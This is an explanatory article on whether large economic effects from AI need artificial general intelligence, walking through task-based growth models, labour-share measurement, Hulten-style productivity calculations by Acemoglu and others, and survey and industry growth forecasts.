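# Whether economic disruption from AI depends on artificial general intelligence, and how economists model where AI-driven growth ends

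## Background: tasks, productivity, income shares and what economists mean by AGI

The economics of artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of how machines that can do mental work change what a country produces, what its people earn from work and who receives the rest of the income. Forecasts vary widely. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites this estimate as very modest. At the other extreme, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the institute of the AI company Anthropic, describes a scenario in which US output is growing 15 percent a year by 2030.

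Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people do. Whether the large estimates of AI's economic effects require AGI, and whether less capable AI would produce only the small ones, depends on how an economy turns particular machine abilities into output, wages and profits. Economists have fairly standard tools for working this out.

### Output, productivity and growth rates

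Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and economic growth is the percentage by which it rises, after inflation. US GDP per person has grown steadily, by roughly 2 percent a year, for 150 years, as Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Total GDP grew faster because the population also grew. GDP misses some of AI's benefits. For example, Korinek and colleagues put no value on the use of AI in unpaid work at home, which is largely outside the national accounts.

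Output can grow because more people work, because firms use more machines and buildings, or because the same people and machines produce more. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, measures the last of these. Economists calculate TFP growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting the growth of labour and the growth of capital, each multiplied by its share of national income. In the economy without AI that Korinek and colleagues use as their baseline, output and capital both grow 2 percent a year and the labour force grows 0.33 percent. Labour receives 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent. TFP growth is then 2 − (0.6 × 0.33) − (0.4 × 2), or about 1 percent a year.

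Output per worker in the same economy grows faster than that, at 1.67 percent a year, because a more productive economy also builds more capital for each worker. A TFP gain of 1 percent can therefore raise output per worker by about 1.7 percent if investment has time to catch up. A reader who compares one forecaster's TFP figure with another's GDP figure will overstate their disagreement or miss it.

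Forecasters also switch between levels ("income doubles by 2040") and growth rates ("4 percent a year"). The annual growth rate is the ratio of the final level to the starting level, raised to the power 1/n, minus one, where n is the number of years. A doubling over 15 years is 2^(1/15) − 1 = 0.047, or 4.7 percent a year. The table applies the same arithmetic to other rates.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 15 years, starting from 100 |
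|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 135 |
| 2.1% | 33 | 137 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 200 |
| 15% | 5 | 814 |
| 30% | 2.6 | about 5,100 |

Growth figures are often misread in two ways. The first is to confuse a doubling from today's level with a doubling relative to what would have happened without AI. If the economy would have grown 2 percent a year without AI, and AI makes it twice as large after 15 years as it would otherwise have been, total growth is 6.8 percent a year (1.02 × 1.047 = 1.068), not the 4.7 percent that would double it from today's level. The second is to read the growth rate reached at the end of a period as the average over it. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent a year, but GDP in 2030 is 32 percent above its path without AI. That gap averages about 7 percentage points of extra growth a year over four years, though nearly all of it opens up after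 2027.

### How income divides between labour and capital

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital (machines, buildings, software and computing equipment). In most models the two add up to one. Korinek and colleagues follow the usual convention for the United States of setting the labour share at 60 percent.

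Official statistics give lower numbers, mostly because they use different definitions. Employees' pay and benefits are easy to count. The labour income of the self-employed is harder to measure, because a plumber who owns a van and tools earns a single income that is partly a wage and partly a return on the equipment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector, as *Estimating the US labor share* explains. Suppose that pay is $45. A plumber who works 2,000 hours is then counted as having $90,000 of labour income, even if the business brought in only $80,000, in which case the implied return on the van and tools is minus $10,000. For 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, the Bureau's method implied a negative return on the capital of the self-employed across the whole economy.

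The Bureau's series also leaves out government, farms and non-profits, and covers about three quarters of the economy. On this measure the labour share first fell below 60 percent in 2005, so the modellers' round number fits the economy of some decades ago better than today's. The share was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A narrower measure, which counts only employees and divides by the income of the whole economy, was 49.6 percent in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

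Owners of capital keep only part of the half of gross income that does not go to employees. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an analysis by DiSalvo and York for the Tax Foundation, a US research group, breaks down that half. Nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income replace worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and almost 10 more go to taxes on production and on corporate profits. In the second quarter of 2026, employees received 68.3 percent of the income left after these two deductions.

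Models contain the same gap. Korinek and colleagues assume a capital stock worth about 3.5 years of output, of which 5 percent wears out each year, so about 17 percentage points of capital's 40 percent share pay for replacement and are not spendable income. Labour shares are therefore comparable only when they use the same definition. If a scenario has labour's share falling from 60 to 45 percent, someone who compared the 45 with the 49.6 percent reported in newspapers would wrongly conclude that the fall was nearly complete.

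### The task model

Nearly all recent work on AI and growth starts from tasks instead of whole jobs. A task is a single type of work, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history, and output combines a great many of them. Machines have been taking over tasks for centuries. Jones and Tonetti mention the combine harvester that replaced threshing by hand, the software and simple machines that replaced typists and lift operators, and the robots that do the spot-welding in car plants. Their formula, with a sum in place of their integral and without a term for general productivity, is:

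Y = [ a₁·y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂·y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + … ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, each y is the amount of one task that gets done, each a is a weight for how much that task matters, and σ measures how easily one task replaces another.

Firms assign each task to labour or capital, whichever does it more cheaply. If a lawyer costs $40 an hour and reviews two contracts in that time, each review costs $20. A firm will not use an AI system that needs $30 of computing per review, however good the system is, but it will switch when the price drops below $20. If lawyers' pay then fell to $25 an hour, a review would cost $12.50, and the work would go back to them if the AI still cost more than that. Whether a task is automated therefore depends on wages and the price of computing as well as on what the machine can do.

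Jones and Tonetti work out a less obvious consequence of this rule. If the machine's cost falls gradually, the firm switches when the two costs are equal, so it saves nothing at that moment. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the pace of machines rather than the much slower pace of people.

In this example the machine takes over the task, which economists call automation. Under augmentation, the lawyer still does the review but gets through more contracts with the machine's help. Korinek and colleagues show that, for the same cost saving, the two add about the same amount to TFP, but they differ in who gets paid. If a firm automates a $20 review at a cost of $19, it saves only $1, but the lawyer loses the full $20 in wages.

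The σ in the formula is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which purchases of one thing rise relative to another when its relative price falls by one percent. When σ is above 1, the two things are substitutes, like a bus and a train on the same route. If bus fares halve, many passengers switch from the train, and the bus company's share of their spending rises. When σ is below 1, the two things are complements, like brickwork and roofing, since a house needs both. If bricklaying became almost free, builders would still have to pay roofers, whose work would then make up most of the bill.

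Suppose output depends on two tasks of equal weight, and a machine multiplies the amount done of one of them by a hundred while the other stays the same. With σ at 2, output rises about thirtyfold. With σ at 0.5, output almost doubles, and doing even more of the first task could never push it past double. Economists call the task that holds output down a weak link, or a bottleneck. Jones gives the example of desktop computers, which have 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Nobody is 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute.

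Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 across tasks, and Jones and Tonetti use a lower value. The evidence for these choices is fairly thin. The 0.5 comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Within a single task, both papers assume that capital can replace labour completely. Together, these assumptions explain why a machine can displace people from one kind of work while raising the value of other people's work.

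### Growth, jobs and income shares can move separately

"Disruption" can mean faster growth, the loss of jobs and wages, or a shift of income from labour to capital. These need not occur together. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) build scenarios for the US budget from different combinations of faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job displacement and a higher capital share.

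The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of income. If AI raises output per worker by half while labour's share falls from 60 to 45 percent, the average wage still rises by 12.5 percent (1.5 × 0.45/0.60 = 1.125), despite the large shift of income to capital. Labour's share would have to fall below 40 percent before the average wage fell. By contrast, when automation saves firms very little, as with the $19 contract review, workers can lose their tasks while output barely grows. Acemoglu and his co-author Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation".

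The average wage can also rise while people in some occupations take pay cuts or spend months looking for other work, so a wage forecast needs a jobs forecast alongside it.

### AGI names an ability, transformative AI an effect

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) defines AGI in a way that fits the task model. For each kind of work, he considers how much compute (computing resources) a machine would need to do what a person does in a unit of time. The amount is infinite for work that no machine can do, and AGI has arrived when it is finite for every kind of work. AGI in this sense is the knowledge of how to turn compute into any kind of work. Restrepo likens it to a recipe, with compute as a separate ingredient that may be scarce.

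The definition is demanding because it covers every kind of work. That includes physical work, where Restrepo assumes that computers can direct machines, and work such as therapy, where he assumes that enough extra compute can make up for a missing human touch. Many readers will doubt the second assumption. The definition is also lenient, because the compute required must be finite but need not be affordable. If matching an hour of a nurse's work took $500 of computing, that would satisfy the definition, and hospitals would still employ nurses. Restrepo says explicitly that AGI makes it feasible to automate everything, but not necessarily sensible. His long-run results, including a labour share that shrinks towards zero, also depend on the assumption that compute grows without limit.

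Other writers use the term more loosely. Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies "post-AGI" to an economy in which AI can perform a large share of valuable cognitive work. Management, professional, sales and office occupations, which Korinek and colleagues class as cognitive, employ 62 percent of American workers. An AI that could do all of those jobs and no others would be unable to do the jobs of more than a third of the workforce, so it would not be AGI in Restrepo's sense.

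Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant the term to be broader than AGI, so that a system lacking many human abilities could still qualify. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that people in business often call AI's present effects transformative or compare AI with electricity, but argues that such effects fall far short of Karnofsky's standard. Karnofsky's colleague Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

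Economists also mix the two concepts. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek quote their instructions to contributors, which described transformative AI by its ability, using Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a data center". Contributors were to assume such a technology and work out its consequences. That is a reasonable exercise, but calling the technology "transformative" assumes that the ability will produce the effect.

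The distinction between transformative AI and AGI affects whether a claim about disruption can be tested. The claim that an upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution needs transformative AI is true by definition wherever AI is the cause, since any AI that produced such an upheaval would be transformative. It therefore doesn't help identify what the AI must be able to do. The claim that disruption needs AGI could be false, because it links an effect to a particular ability. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and no physical work, which is well short of AGI, yet growth still reaches 15 percent a year. They attach no probability to that outcome. AGI could also exist without causing much disruption. If it cost $500 for an hour of nursing, it would change very little until computing became cheaper.

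## Separating forecasts of AI capability from forecasts of its economic effects

Every forecast of AI's economic effect combines a claim about what machines will be able to do with a claim about how the economy will use them. In 2023, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in US output per worker for ten years. According to *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a compilation of such estimates, the economists assumed that AI could manage tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, excluded physical jobs, and started the ten years only once businesses had widely adopted the technology. Readers who expect AI to pass level 4 soon can therefore reject the 1.5-point estimate without disputing the economics. The estimate is also compatible with little extra growth this decade if businesses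 adopt AI slowly.

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, traces this range to three disputes: whether AI will master work with no clear measure of success, such as teaching; how far regulation and habit will slow adoption; and whether AI can produce new ideas. Only the dispute over adoption is purely economic. The dispute over new ideas is partly about capability and partly about economics, because it depends on whether AI can do research and how much growth extra research brings.

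### Whether large effects need AGI

One view is that growth cannot change dramatically until machines can replace people altogether. As long as people must do some of the work, the number of workers and the speed at which they work limit output, and the population grows slowly. Research faces the same limit because it depends on the supply of researchers.

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, puts numbers on this view by comparing two imagined economies. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", which stands for AGI, it can replace them. Output in each is:

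Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ω·N))^0.65

Here K is capital, L is the number of human workers, A is the level of technology, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of workers each agent is equivalent to, between 1 and 10. In Tool World, AI makes each researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive, so A grows a little faster. In Agent World, firms buy computing equipment to run agents, which work in both production and research. The price of computing falls 15 percent a year until it reaches a floor, so N can grow much faster than L. In both worlds, new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

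Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. Growth averaged 1.8 percent a year without AI, 2.0 percent in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World. Some runs with explosive growth raise the Agent World average, and its median is 4.6 percent. Those runs also inflate the report's headline result that Agent World's economy is on average 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. At the two median growth rates, it would be about 1.7 times as large ((1.046/1.020)^20 = 1.65). In about 2 percent of runs, Tool World finished ahead because agents were inefficient and computing was scarce. The growth gap between the two worlds depended most on how many agents a unit of computing can run. Sytsma had no direct evidence for that number and let it vary a thousandfold.

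These results cannot show that AGI is necessary for fast growth, because AI in Tool World takes over no tasks from workers and speeds up only research tasks. An AI that did half of all office work would fit neither world. Sytsma presents the two worlds as extremes and expects reality to fall between them.

The simulations suggest that partly automating research achieves little. Agent World's advantage stays small while agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, but reaches 25 points of growth or more by 2045 when they make up over 90 percent. Part of that jump comes from the size of the research workforce, which is 1.3 times as large as it would be without agents when they are a quarter of all researchers, and ten times as large when they are 90 percent.

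Other researchers expect large effects well before AGI. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, argues that AI could cause a short surge in growth without automating every task, if the automation happened within about ten years. For example, if AI that falls short of AGI eventually raised output by 50 percent, the gain would add about 1 percent to growth each year if spread over 40 years. Over five years, it would add more than 8 percent a year, after which growth would fall back.

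GATE, a model by Potlogea, Ho and others at Epoch AI, produces growth above 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, according to Cunningham's compilation. The compilation also quotes 12 percent growth with 40 percent of tasks automated, so the result is sensitive to the model's settings. In GATE, a single far-sighted planner chooses investment, and the optimal spending on AI in 2025 is about $25 trillion, compared with about $450 billion in total capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle that year. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, does not expect 30 percent average growth in the United States over the next ten years. GATE shows that fast growth without AGI is consistent with standard economics, but it is weaker evidence of how likely that growth is.

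The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even AGI would have large economic effects soon. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a new ability changes the economy only after firms have built products around it, trained their staff and reorganised their work, and after laws have adapted. This took decades with electricity, computing and the internet. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 percent a year and was remarkable for how long it lasted. They allow that AGI might eventually raise growth to 10 percent a year, but expect the slowest sectors to hold back the rest.

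They also argue that nobody could tell when AGI had arrived. A nuclear explosion leaves no doubt that the bomb works. AGI has no such test, whichever way one defines it:

- Some definitions use effects on the world. OpenAI's 2018 definition was "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people, which no laboratory test can settle.
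- Some ask whether a system understands and reasons as people do, which is hard to observe.
- The most common use test scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect displaced workers to move to tasks that machines have not yet taken over. That could happen if AGI means AI that can do most work. But under Restrepo's definition, AGI can do every kind of work, so people would keep only the tasks that they do more cheaply or that others want a person to do. The economist Tom Cunningham admits that he had worked on AI for two years before he took this meaning seriously. His draft essay *Taking AGI Literally* (2026) concludes that "things would go bananas" if computers could do everything people can.

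Adoption may also be faster than it was for earlier technologies. Electrification took about 40 years and computerisation about 20, and Shenk points out that AI could do some of the work of adoption itself, such as preparing applications for regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about self-improving AI, which might have some abrupt effects. Their case that AGI has no visible threshold is stronger than their case that its effects will take decades. Even without a threshold, steadily improving abilities could change an economy a great deal within ten years.

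They expect AI to have transformative effects long before it matches people in every respect, which is compatible with the view that large effects can come before AGI. They also deny that any particular level of ability would trigger those effects.

### Which definitions of AGI current systems meet

As of December 2026, the best AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can work in large teams and have helped solve famous open problems in mathematics. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described the state of the art by citing an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50 percent reliability. AI is less capable at physical work, and in May 2026 Shenk noted that robots still struggled to fold laundry.

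Systems with these abilities satisfy definitions that require human-level answers to exam questions in mathematics or computer science. They do not satisfy Restrepo's definition, because they cannot do a nurse's or a roofer's work. OpenAI's definition falls between these because it covers "most" work rather than all of it. Cognitive occupations employ most American workers, so an AI that outperformed people in all of them could meet OpenAI's definition without robots. Current models can do many tasks in those jobs, but they cannot do most of the jobs from start to finish without supervision.

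Amodei's "country of geniuses" requires AI that is smarter than the best people in most fields, works on its own for long periods, uses digital tools, coordinates many copies of itself and works much faster than people. *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on his essay, judged that tool use was well advanced and that AI was already fast enough in some fields, but that intelligence, autonomy and coordination were still significant obstacles. Coordination has improved since, and the best models now solve mathematics problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, but nobody has shown the same across most fields.

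Someone who says that AGI has arrived and someone who says that it is years away may agree about what AI can do. A list of the tasks that AI can do, with the cost and reliability of each, is more useful for judging an economic forecast than the label "AGI".

### What economists expect from a given level of capability

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated forecasts of capability from forecasts of economic effects by describing levels of AI capability and asking what would follow from each. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. They usually combine the company employees and policy researchers into one group of 52 AI experts. Only about 3 percent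 of the invited economists and AI experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The researchers weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone invited.

Respondents considered three scenarios for 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and in some homes robots can unload a dishwasher.
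- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents. Robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The rapid scenario is therefore stricter than Restrepo's AGI on cost, but looser on breadth because it covers most tasks rather than all. On average, economists put the probability of slow progress at 38.6 percent, moderate progress at 47.4 percent and rapid progress at 14 percent. In software, AI has roughly reached the slow scenario four years early, so a survey taken today might give different odds.

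The table shows the economists' median forecasts. "Overall" means their forecast given everything they believe about AI. Growth rates are averages over the five years before each date.

| Economists' medians | Latest figure in survey | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
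| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

The rapid scenario would be a large change, but it has historical precedents. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, notes that the richest tenth last held 80 percent of US wealth in 1939. Only part of the fall in labour force participation comes from AI. Economists expect 59.2 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if progress is slow, and a further 4.2 points fewer if it is rapid. That difference is about 11 million people in an adult population of 270 million, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million.

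The other groups expected broadly similar changes but faster growth than the economists did. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, the AI experts' medians were 5.3 percent growth, 54 percent participation and 80 percent of wealth held by the richest tenth. The superforecasters' medians were 4.0, 54.6 and 75 percent, and the public's were 4.5, 57.7 and 80 percent. The paper's abstract gives growth of "around 4%" for experts in general, higher than the economists' 3.5 percent.

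Economists were also very unsure. Assuming rapid progress, they gave an 80 percent chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1 and 7 percent. When explaining why capable AI would add so little, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption, which is also Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument. Some also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

### Whether forecasters disagree about AI or about economics

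Cunningham had argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and much less about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts, which measures how widely they are spread. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one and used a standard identity:

Total variance = average variance within each scenario + variance between the scenarios' average outcomes

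They then divided each part into the uncertainty that individual economists expressed about their own forecasts and the differences between economists. For GDP growth in 2030, the shares were:

| Share of total variance | Individual uncertainty | Differences between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

The scenarios therefore account for about 5 percent of total variance, and most of that share reflects uncertainty rather than disagreement between economists. Differences between economists make up 16.4 percent of total variance, but only 0.3 percentage points of that, or about 2 percent of the disagreement, concern which scenario will happen. The rest concerns how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario, so on this evidence economists disagree far more about economics than about AI.

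That conclusion depends heavily on how little growth economists expect from rapid AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, as they roughly expect, differences of that size shift their overall forecasts by only about 0.1 points (0.10 × 1). Their growth forecasts within a given scenario have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Disagreement about the probability of rapid progress would have a larger effect than disagreement within scenarios only if rapid progress added more than about 6 points to growth and disagreement within scenarios did not also increase.

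So anything that made economists understate growth in the rapid scenario would also have biased the decomposition. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have anchored on past data, which the survey displayed prominently. The overall forecasts for 2030 give some reason to suspect this, since the median growth forecasts of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public all fell between 2.4 and 2.5 percent, almost exactly the recent average. But economists gave substantive reasons for their forecasts and expected TFP growth to double in the rapid scenario. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely but made similar economic forecasts, which could reflect either conviction or the same anchoring.

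The rapid scenario describes AI that outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks for the same cost as human labor. That is an extreme assumption, which weakens the objection that the scenario was too mild. But respondents who departed from the wording most often assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, so what they imagined was milder than the written scenario only in physical work. The scenario also sets only a minimum, and the researchers say it may not represent the most extreme beliefs in the AI industry. The survey is good evidence of what economists expect, but weaker evidence of what AI close to AGI would do to the economy.

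### Growth forecasts from the AI industry

AI company leaders and other insiders predict far faster growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects several examples. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop treats that as growth of 100 percent a year, but doublings need not be annual, and three in a decade would mean growth of 23 percent a year.

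Amodei's figure is at least three times the economists' 3.3 percent for 2030 in the rapid scenario. Some of that gap comes from the AI he has in mind, which would go well beyond the rapid scenario in ability and arrive earlier. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027. He says such AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He also runs a company whose value depends partly on such expectations, which is a reason to check his assumptions separately from his growth figure.

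Amodei's forecast is also not typical of people who work on AI. The AI experts in the survey, about half of them employees of AI companies, expected 3.7 percent growth by 2030 if progress was rapid. Karger and colleagues did not ask anyone about 50 million artificial geniuses, so we cannot tell from their survey whether economists would dispute Amodei's growth figure or only his view of what AI will soon be able to do.

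## Estimating the output gain from AI that falls short of AGI

Most published estimates for AI that can do some work but not all of it come from one short calculation. The forecaster multiplies the share of the economy's spending that goes to tasks AI affects by the percentage AI saves on them. The result is roughly the gain in total factor productivity (TFP). If firms spend a tenth of their money on tasks that AI makes 20 percent cheaper, TFP rises by about 2 percent. The rule is a version of a theorem the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Economists who apply it to AI get answers that differ tenfold because they disagree about the inputs.

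### Why Hulten's theorem holds for small changes and fails for large ones

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, derives the rule from the task model. GDP is the sum, over all tasks, of each task's price times the amount that gets done. Suppose AI lets the same people and machines do slightly more of one task. Output rises directly, and firms also move workers between tasks as prices change. For a small improvement the second effect is negligible. In a competitive economy, firms have already moved workers around until an extra hour is worth the same in every task, so moving one more hour gains almost nothing. That leaves:

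TFP gain ≈ (spending share of task 1 × saving on task 1) + (spending share of task 2 × saving on task 2) + …

The rule needs competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output.

When the saving is large, the spending shares change along the way, and the result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If the relative cost of labour and capital stays the same, the exact gain from a saving c on tasks that make up a share s of spending is:

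TFP gain = [(1 − s) + s × (1 − c)^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ)) − 1

When σ equals 1, this becomes (1 − c)^(−s) − 1. The table compares it with the simple product for tasks that make up a tenth of spending.

| Saving on the tasks | Simple product | Exact, σ = 0.5 | Exact, σ = 1 | Exact, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| 80% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 17.5% | 40% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 20.8% | 58% | 990% |

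The choice of σ hardly matters for a saving of 27 percent, but it matters more than everything else in the forecast for a saving of 99 percent. With σ at 0.5, the value Acemoglu uses, the simple product underestimates the gain from large savings because it ignores the extra work that firms give to the cheaper task. Even if that task became free, the gain could not exceed 23 percent, because the other tasks, which make up nine tenths of spending, would limit output.

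### Acemoglu's calculation, input by input

Acemoglu multiplies four numbers.

The first is the share of work that AI could affect, which Acemoglu puts at 20 percent. He bases this on a study led by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI, in which the language model GPT-4 rated more than 19,000 work tasks. He counts a task only if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it, then weights occupations by the wages paid in them.

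The second is the share of that work for which AI will be profitable within ten years, 23 percent. Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated this figure for computer vision, such as checking products by camera. Acemoglu applies it to all AI because he has no better estimate, and acknowledges that this is not a harmless assumption.

The third is the saving in labour cost, 27 percent, which is the average of the results from two experiments. In one, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave white-collar workers writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, and those with ChatGPT finished 40 percent faster. In the other, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed customer service staff as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The staff resolved problems about 14 percent faster with it, although the best fifth did not improve.

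The fourth is labour's share of costs in the affected industries, 53.5 percent, because a saving on wages leaves the cost of equipment and buildings unchanged. Together they give:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

TFP is therefore 0.66 percent higher after ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. Including a third experiment, in which programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot wrote a standard piece of web software 56 percent faster, would raise the ten-year figure to 0.89 percent. Acemoglu leaves the experiment out of his main estimate because the task was narrow.

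Some writers instead quote 0.71 percent, which comes from the April 2024 first draft. Using a labour share of 0.57 instead of 0.535 reproduces that figure. The later working paper and the journal article both give 0.66 percent. Economists often cite the article as Acemoglu (2025), after the year of the printed issue.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is probably too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear measure of success. Diagnosing, advising and hiring have no such measure. He classes 27 percent of the affected work as hard for AI to learn and assumes a labour saving of only 7 percent on it, half of what the customer service study found. This lowers the ten-year gain to 0.53 percent. He makes clear that the 7 percent is a guess, but the gain would still be 0.48 percent if AI saved no labour on hard tasks.

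He estimates that GDP would be 0.93 to 1.16 percent higher after ten years, once investment has caught up, or about 1.75 times the gain in TFP. A stronger investment response raises the upper estimate to 1.56 percent, but he points out that GDP overstates the benefit because people must consume less to pay for the extra investment.

### The same formula with larger inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence:

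0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

Total factor productivity is 6.8 percent higher after ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows the two groups of inputs side by side. The last column below starts with Acemoglu's inputs and changes them one at a time.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year gain if only this input changes |
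|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 1.99% |
| Part profitable within ten years | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.44% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.98% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.71% |

Aghion and Bunel's result depends most on the share of work affected, which is also their weakest input. Their figure of 60 percent comes from a study that rated the abilities each job requires, not its separate tasks, and they assume that the share of GDP affected is similar. They then apply a 40 percent saving to all the profitable work in this broad category, although the experiments behind that saving tested tasks that suited AI unusually well.

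Their case is stronger on profitability. Acemoglu's 23 percent assumes that AI gets no cheaper for ten years. If the cost of computing falls 22 percent a year, as it had recently, Svanberg's method gives about 50 percent. Their larger estimate of the saving comes partly from a customer service study that Acemoglu also used. That study found a gain of 14 percent in the first month and about 25 percent after three months, and they use the later figure.

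Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, using the lowest and highest values they consider plausible. A forecaster can therefore support almost any modest growth figure with evidence published in 2024.

### The OECD and Goldman Sachs estimates on the same scale

*Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), an OECD paper, applies the method industry by industry and estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. The estimate includes two effects beyond the direct saving. Cheaper accounting or software also lowers costs for the firms that buy it, which raises the total. But if AI helps only a few industries and demand for their services is soon met, spending shifts towards work that AI has barely improved, and overall growth slows.

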